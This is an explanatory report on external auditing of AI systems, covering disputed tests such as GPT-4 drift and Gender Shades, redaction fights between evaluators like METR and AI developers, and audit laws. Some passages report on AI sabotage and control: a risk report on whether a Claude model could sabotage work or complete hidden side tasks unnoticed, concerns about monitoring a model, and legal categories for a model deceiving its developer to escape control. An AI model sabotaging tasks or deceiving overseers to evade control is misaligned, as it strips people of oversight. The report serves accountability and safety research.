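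Narayanan and Kapoor's test did not show that GPT-4's ability was unchanged, because a model's guesses are poor evidence of what it could do with a better prompt. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used a mixture of primes and other numbers. The March version of GPT-4 scored 84% and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. Narayanan and Kapoor had also noticed this. The numbers they tested were unusually hard, as they had excluded any with a factor below 30, which may explain why they found so little difference between the versions.

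The original claim that GPT-4's behaviour had drifted therefore held up, and it mattered to customers. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code directly, its product could have broken in June even if the code was as good as before. But many readers drew an unsound inference from a test that contained only one kind of number.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up, 2018–2019

Gender Shades, a study that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018, tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. Common collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, so software could score well on average and still do poorly on them. The researchers assembled photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. They compared error rates for each combination of sex and skin type.

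All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. For this group, Gizmodo reported error rates of 34.7% for IBM, 34.5% for the Chinese company Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft. IBM and Face++ were wrong less than 1% of the time on lighter-skinned men.

In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same companies with the same photographs and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. They published the results in January 2019.

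| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three companies in the original study, Gender Shades, had released new versions that made far fewer errors. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates, which suggests that the audit had an effect. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence of an effect, because nobody had measured their systems in 2017 and they might have improved just as much.

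The retest also could not show how far the improvement extended beyond these photographs. The researchers had not given the companies the collection, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild it, so a company could have tuned its product to those faces. A replication with new photographs would have tested whether the improvement extended to other faces.

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of only 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The difference came largely from how IBM treated confidence scores, the software's estimates of how likely each label is to be correct. IBM counted only labels with a confidence above 99%, while the researchers counted whichever label the software scored as more likely. Suppose the software mislabels 17 of 100 faces, but only 58 of its labels have a confidence above 99%, and 2 of those are wrong. The error rate is 17% if all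 the labels count and 3.4% if only those 58 do. Both figures are correct, but the lower one applies only if customers discard the other 42 labels.

#### Amazon's objections

Within a day, Matt Wood, the head of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded to the follow-up in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, calling the paper misleading for several reasons.

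Wood objected that the researchers had tested the wrong function. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as sex, while facial recognition, which police use, matches a face to a particular person. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a guess about someone's sex to narrow a search. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told Congress that recognition is only one of several facial analysis tasks that can cause harm.

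Amazon was right that a 31.4% error rate in labelling sex is not an error rate in identifying suspects, but the researchers had not said it was. An open letter in their defence, quoted by DevClass, made this point. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* reports that 26 researchers signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio.

Wood also complained that the test used an outdated version, saying that Amazon had made significant improvements in November. Buolamwini answered that some customers continue to use old versions, and asked how many had switched. The test took place in August, so the result was still valid for the product at that time, but readers in January needed to know that the product had changed.

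The argument over confidence scores was more substantial. Amazon recommended that police use a 99% threshold, but the paper did not apply one. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also criticized this omission, quoting Amazon's advice to use 99% or more wherever an error could harm the people pictured. Buolamwini replied that software can give a wrong match a high confidence score, and that users often keep the default settings. Her best supporting evidence came from an Amazon customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the software only to generate leads and that officers made the decisions.

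Amazon said it could not reproduce the result. It had run the newest version on more than 12,000 photographs, covering 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But Amazon had not repeated the original test, because it used a different version and different photographs, and sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type. Buolamwini pointed out that Amazon had disclosed too little about the photographs for anyone to assess its test.

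Running the August and November versions on the original photographs, both with and without the 99% threshold, could have distinguished between the explanations. The update would explain the disagreement if the errors disappeared only with the November version, and the threshold would explain it if they disappeared from both versions at 99%. AWS said that it had offered to collaborate and that the researchers had not responded.

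Later in 2019, a neutral body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. When judging whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. Recognition software in general therefore had a problem with some of the same groups, although NIST's result did not settle Amazon's error rate in labelling sex. In June 2020, amid protests over racial justice, Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition for at least a year. It did not present the pause as a concession about the test.

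### Two disputes from 2026

The argument over ChatGPT Health is mainly about validity. OpenAI did not deny that its product gave the answers the Mount Sinai doctors recorded, but it objected that real users have a conversation. Sending the same prompts again would not answer that objection. To resolve the dispute, which remains open, researchers would need to test ChatGPT Health itself with simulated or real patients who answer its follow-up questions.

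The dispute over ChatGPT's alerts to parents is about whether the test accounts had finished linking. A rerun would help here, but neither side has published one, so the question is also unresolved.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Notifying the developer before publication can catch simple mistakes in time to correct them. The Gender Shades researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and the results became public on 9 February 2018. The companies had 52 days to respond but no control over publication. IBM used the time to prepare an update, and Buolamwini presented IBM's new results alongside the old ones.

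Notifying a developer before publication works best if the auditor also asks specific questions. If Raji and Buolamwini had asked Amazon in August which threshold and version it considered appropriate, they could have reported results under Amazon's conditions as well as their own. A developer that could have objected before publication but waited until afterward has a weaker case.

Sharing transcripts is the easiest next step. New graders can mark the original answers without sending any prompts, and the developer can look for errors in the set-up, such as an account registered with the wrong age. Some auditors cannot share everything, because the transcripts contain private information or a contract forbids it.

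If the two sides still disagree, they can rerun the test together. They should agree in advance on the system version, prompts, settings and scoring rules, and write down which results would support each side. Otherwise the losing side can easily find a new objection. The developer may need to keep an old version available. Both sides should receive the full set of answers at the same time.

A neutral second team is useful when neither side trusts the other to run the test. LMArena did this for Llama 4 Maverick when it ranked the public version and found it far below the version Meta had advertised. The second team needs access to the same system, which only the developer may be able to provide. In its reply to the researchers, Amazon said nobody could download its system to test it elsewhere, but it would welcome working with NIST on a suitable test.

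### Whether to publish the prompts

Publishing prompts lets other researchers find mistakes that the original team missed. Narayanan and Kapoor could see that every number in the test was prime only because Chen and colleagues had released their data, and they thanked the team for making the experiments so easy to reproduce. A summary such as "500 questions about prime numbers" would have hidden the problem.

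Once prompts are public, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would then partly measure memorization. To guard against this in their programming test, Chen and colleagues used the 50 newest easy problems on a practice website. The earliest public solutions to these problems dated from December 2022. A new test set carries the same risk once someone publishes it.

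Some prompts, such as working jailbreaks, are also dangerous in themselves. There is no such reason to withhold a question about prime numbers.

An auditor can publish a random half of the prompts and hold back the rest for later tests. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 12% of the prompts in each half of a set of 800. A year after publication, the rate is 3% on the 400 public prompts and 11% on the 400 secret ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that the developer fixed the published questions without fixing much of the underlying fault. The auditor has to prevent the developer from keeping the secret prompts during the test, or write new ones of the same kind each time.

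The auditor can also publish a fingerprint of the secret file before testing begins, as developers can do with a model's weights. In a dispute, a neutral team can open the file, confirm that nobody has altered it and rerun the test. For dangerous prompts, the public report can give the subjects, number of attempts and scoring rules, while only the developer and a vetted second team see the wording.

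The public half has to be chosen at random, because an auditor who picked the prompts could publish only the best ones. In the GPT-4 case, a random half would have contained 250 numbers, all prime, so a careful reader could still have spotted the flaw.

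## Who controls the evidence: confidentiality, redaction and trust

Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, because the questions and answers were public. Readers seldom have that chance when an auditor works from a company's private files. Measures that reassure a developer about sharing confidential material with outsiders, such as redaction (removing passages before publication), tend to make readers trust the report less, because the developer has removed some of the evidence.

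### What developers are protecting

In October 2026 Anthropic said it does not publish everything that bears on safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf.

That solution creates a new risk for the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes private talks between evaluators and the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, based on accounts from unnamed people who knew about the talks. Both companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. They could do this without bad faith, and METR has agreements with both companies.

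The talks covered two ways to prevent leaks. The developer's employees could watch the embedded team as it worked, or evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. If employees watch, an engineer may say less about a broken test in front of a colleague, and the observers would learn what the evaluators suspect. A ban on working at two companies at once would require more evaluators, who are scarce. METR had between 21 and 50 staff in January, so the six it has placed at Anthropic would have been between about 12% and 29% of its staff.

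Evaluators have secrets too, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the "mutual privacy" problem and suggests cryptography and special hardware as possible solutions. These methods suit audits that run tests on a model, but they help less with the work of an embedded evaluator, who has to read internal documents and talk to people.

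### Two security incidents at METR

Developers can also point out that evaluators' own defences are imperfect. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, attackers stole an API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and ran up about $600,000 of usage on public models. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for the usage, which may partly explain the delay.

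In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its internet-facing systems. They tried and failed to get internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. After investigating with its security consultants, METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. It still treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

*METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing blog post, also points out that a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data, and that a stranger had to report it. This is compatible with METR's view, since exposed data is not necessarily stolen and unpublished test results are not necessarily a developer's secrets. It is still an awkward admission for an organisation that asks companies for their most confidential files.

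The stolen key gave the attackers only what a paying customer could have had. Weeks of unnoticed access to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious. The incidents therefore support demands for expiring access, for logs that somebody reads, and for keeping sensitive files on the developer's own machines. They don't justify cutting findings from a report, because better security at METR would not change what a rival could learn from a published paragraph.

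According to EconoTimes, the *Financial Times* has reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments, so evaluators are not obviously the weakest point.

### When the secret is also the evidence

Auditors object that the details a company most wants to hide are often the ones that bear on risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research is likely to be the company's records of how quickly its methods are improving, which a competitor would also like to read.

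Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR could freely state its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

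A company that thinks AI development is moving dangerously fast has good safety reasons to withhold details that would speed it up. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation, and readers cannot tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other experts who saw the evidence might have reached a different conclusion. If the evidence had been clear, readers could reasonably have relied on METR's account of what it showed.

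Anthropic's August risk report is an earlier example of what an outsider can add by reading the private version. In the published version, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential text that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

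The public sentence was literally consistent with 1.97. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty Anthropic described, so the wording implied a margin that the evidence did not support. This mattered because Anthropic later cited the absence of a sustained doubling in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. By November, most of the METR staff who worked on the October assessment thought the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled. The public would not have known how close the August estimate was to 2 if no one had read both versions.

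### The terms that the companies agreed

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported that in private talks, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

In September, OpenAI had already proposed principles for outside assessors that would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then set out protocols for the November pilots, including disclosure periods, a way to resolve disputes, and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually requires people who have seen one company's secrets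 to wait before taking certain other work.

The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for non-public information, but cannot veto a report | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
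| Delay before publication | – | OpenAI may ask for one | OpenAI may ask for one |
| Results on internal-only models | – | – | Transluce may not publish them |
| What employees say | – | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | – |
| Choice of the evaluator's staff | – | – | OpenAI approves each person |
| Cooling-off period | – | In OpenAI's protocols | In OpenAI's protocols |
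| Appeals | – | In OpenAI's protocols | To OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Right to describe what is missing | METR can say whether Anthropic made cuts and whether findings depend on them | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions | Transluce can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's lack of a veto attracted the most attention. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) ran under a headline saying that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. The report appeared three weeks later with most of its best evidence missing. Anthropic had described its redaction rights as narrow, and they may well be narrow in subject. But a narrow right can still remove most of the important evidence if all of that evidence concerns the same subject the right covers.

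OpenAI's terms appear more restrictive on paper, but its pilots have only just begun, so nobody can compare the results yet. The clause protecting Apollo's unfavourable findings is useful because it stops OpenAI from cutting a passage merely because it is embarrassing. But if the passage is also confidential, OpenAI may request the cut, even if the passage contains the evidence for Apollo's conclusion.

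Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish only results from tests on released models. Apollo has argued that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, before a model is released. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on an internal one, it cannot publish the second finding, which matters more.

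#### Confirming what employees say

Apollo cannot publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer tells an evaluator that her team routinely ignores a certain alarm, Apollo must find separate evidence, such as logs of unanswered alarms, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

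The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a public report should not rest on office gossip. But when assessors request attestation, the company learns what somebody has said and, on a small team, may also learn who said it. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. Its value will depend on how often OpenAI uses it to confirm something unwelcome. Readers of a published refusal learn that a claim exists but not what it is.

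The right to describe such limits may be the most valuable term the evaluators obtained. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot. It does not give evaluators the missing evidence, but it prevents a developer from restricting an audit and then presenting the result as evidence that the system has no problems.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The employees who deal with outside evaluators also take risks. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its separate inquiry.

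OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

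The three published a four-page letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts on social media:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
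- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter says that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them in work with other companies.

The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

These accounts conflict less directly than they first appear to. OpenAI could believe both that Korbak gave METR something he should not have and that this had nothing to do with his views on safety. It could also have used a minor breach as a pretext. As of 9 October, OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons, so the public did not know what information it thinks the three mishandled, which rules it thinks they broke, or whether anything improper passed to METR. The evidence for what OpenAI told Korbak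 is his own account of a conversation.

The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Their worst fear has not come true, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. That agreement restricts access, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the cause.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack depended on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. An employee in that position now knows that a colleague who handled such contacts lost his job, but not what he is supposed to have done wrong. OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing the three cases by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

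### Checking a report with parts missing

Someone who has read a redacted passage in full can tell other readers how much it matters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) used four criteria to judge the redactions in that report, Anthropic's own assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

| Criterion | What METR asks |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information is missing, and how much? |
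| Justification | Is the company's stated reason correct? |
| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? |
| Materiality | Does any cut bear on a point where METR disagrees with the company? |

Anthropic made five redactions. It labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security to the label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

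This is more useful than a general assurance because METR checked each label against the hidden text and disagreed with some of them. However, counting redactions misses information that was never in the report. During this review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and METR did not judge whether those answers belonged in the public report.

Some of what Anthropic told METR privately changed METR's assessment. In one experiment, Anthropic had measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. In other cases, private answers led METR to downgrade or withdraw an objection. METR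 reported these exchanges publicly, so readers at least know that its final ratings depend partly on evidence they cannot see.

#### Why the number of cuts says little

A hypothetical example shows why readers need such statements. Suppose an auditor collects 20 pieces of evidence about a model, 10 reassuring and 10 worrying, and the developer redacts 10. If it redacts 5 of each kind, the published half gives a fair picture. If it redacts 3 reassuring pieces and 7 worrying ones, readers see 7 reassuring pieces and 3 worrying ones, and the model looks much safer than it is. The number of redactions is the same in both cases. This can happen even if the developer intends no bias, because the worrying evidence might contain more technical detail.

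The auditor could expose the problem by reporting only that 3 reassuring and 7 worrying pieces of evidence are missing, which would reveal nothing about their content. But real evidence is seldom so easy to sort, so this would work badly for the ambiguous material in the October assessment of Anthropic.

For that assessment, METR instead published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A plain list is enough when the cuts are minor. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the missing parts were details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

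#### Giving someone the full version

All of these statements still come from the auditor, who may have misjudged the evidence. A stricter check is to give the complete report to someone else. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare them with the public version and ask why a passage was removed. It will also see any results on internal-only models. Transluce will also record its working conditions using a published standard, AEF-1.

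The committee has authority that an evaluator lacks, but it belongs to the foundation's board, and the public cannot tell whether it objected to anything. A regulator with the full text would have less reason to protect OpenAI, but it might lack the staff to understand the material or be slow to act.

Another option is to let a second evaluator read the same confidential evidence and write its own conclusions before seeing the first team's. If the two agreed, readers would have some protection against one team's errors of judgement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team would help with repeatability, but more people would see the confidential evidence.

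None of these checks detects a softened sentence, which, unlike a redaction, leaves no mark for readers to see. Ottenheimer notes that OpenAI gave METR feedback on the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" of the Hugging Face report, and that METR's researchers incorporated it. Such feedback can make a report more accurate, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's comments weakened this one. Evaluators could publish a short log of the changes they made at the developer's suggestion.

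### Who chooses the auditor, and who can end the work

Even a complete report might be too favorable if its author needed the developer's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters is a concern. Anthropic's own standard says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR does well on financial independence, since it takes no money from AI companies. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The $400,000 of free usage in the Hugging Face investigation is about half of one percent of that sum, so METR could probably risk displeasing OpenAI.

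Operational independence is harder to achieve. METR can test models with public weights without asking anyone, and has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased Claude or GPT model. Its staff at Anthropic work in the company's offices and on its equipment. Read strictly, Anthropic's standard would rule out every embedded evaluator, so the company presumably means something narrower, such as that an evaluator should not rely on a single developer to stay in business.

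Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a firm that a developer might want to buy still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer, and a rule against evaluators holding equity in developers does not cover this.

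#### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The claim that METR is too close relies partly on its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and that by this standard METR might have to recuse itself.

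METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate, and later judged that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish either judgment. Friendship could still affect which questions METR asks or how it reads ambiguous evidence, and published criticism cannot rule that out. Stricter recusal rules would help, but they would be hard to apply in a field of a few hundred people, many of whom have worked together.

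The point about authority is much harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be careful not to offend the developer, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected some decisions in its Frontier Risk Report. Money from a common fund or a charity does not remove this pressure, because the developer still controls access to its building and models.

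Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI in December shows that an evaluator can speak out while still negotiating access. Other evaluators will learn something about the risk of complaining from whether Apollo now gets wider access, narrower access or none. A contract could reduce that risk by guaranteeing access for a fixed term and requiring the developer to publish its reasons if it ends the work early.

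## What laws and standards ask of an outside audit

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce work inside AI companies by invitation. In December 2026, no American law in force required the developer of a leading AI model to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from January 2028. California and New York rely on disclosure, the European Union has a voluntary code backed by a binding law, and a bill in Congress would go further than any of these. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

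| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who needs an audit | Who does it | Access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In force, voluntary | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | "Appropriate" | A summary, where managing the risk requires one |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Nobody | – | – | How far outside evaluators took part |
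| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody | – | – | The developer's own safety disclosures |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | An independent third party with relevant expertise | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Bill | Large developers | An independent third party | The same, plus staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report |
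| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Bill | Very large developers | A verifier licensed by the government | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | Employers that use hiring software | An independent auditor | Data on how the tool treats applicants | A summary of the results |

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. The chairs of the code of practice describe it as a voluntary way to comply with the Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. In January, Brundage and colleagues named Meta and the Chinese companies as notable exceptions.

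Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A developer can skip this if the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a great deal because few people do this work. A developer that offered a week of access and kept a veto over publication might truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the developer's efforts had been reasonable.

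The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives examples of the access evaluators might need, including access to internal activity, gradients, the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. But it requires only "appropriate" access and does not define the term, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels AL1 to AL3. The code does say that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, so if several developers host embedded evaluators, the Commission could argue that a few days of black-box testing is no longer enough.

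The code's safety chapter applies to models, not the products built on them, although developers should consider those products when they assess a model's risks. The chapter does not cover most of the faults that outsiders found in ChatGPT's health advice and alerts to parents.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power to get access matters most for auditing, because it does not depend on the developer's choice of evaluator.

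Using that power takes staff. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation to expand this work to at least 160 people by 2030.

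ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to data under Article 40 and requires OpenAI to pay for a yearly independent audit. The audit covers OpenAI's compliance with the duties of a very large search engine, not the dangers of the underlying model.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

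SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but only four kinds count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

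The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the duty to report, as Goyal and colleagues point out, because nobody died or was injured. The law therefore did not require a report that could have led to a state investigation, and the public depended on OpenAI's decision to invite METR and Redwood. The FRONTIER Act would remove the requirement of death or injury for loss of control and for access to weights, so a similar attack might well be reportable under it.

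After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resembles California's law. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois change as adding independent verification to rules based on developers' own documents.

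### The first state audit duty

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Each large developer will need an annual audit of its compliance with the law and of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

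The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets detailed terms for outside audits in its engrossed text, a version from before final passage. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer can redact trade secrets from the public report, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

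This audit mainly checks whether a company does what it said it would do. Suppose a developer's published plan promises three days of testing for biological dangers before each release. If the records show three days of testing, the developer has complied, even if three days is far too short. An auditor could in principle complete the audit without prompting the model. The audit would still be useful, because outsiders currently cannot tell whether companies follow their own plans.

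### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, H.R. 9925, would require both kinds of audit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

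The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier would judge whether the company's plan and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, and could conclude, for example, that three days of testing is too short.

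The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce a finding.

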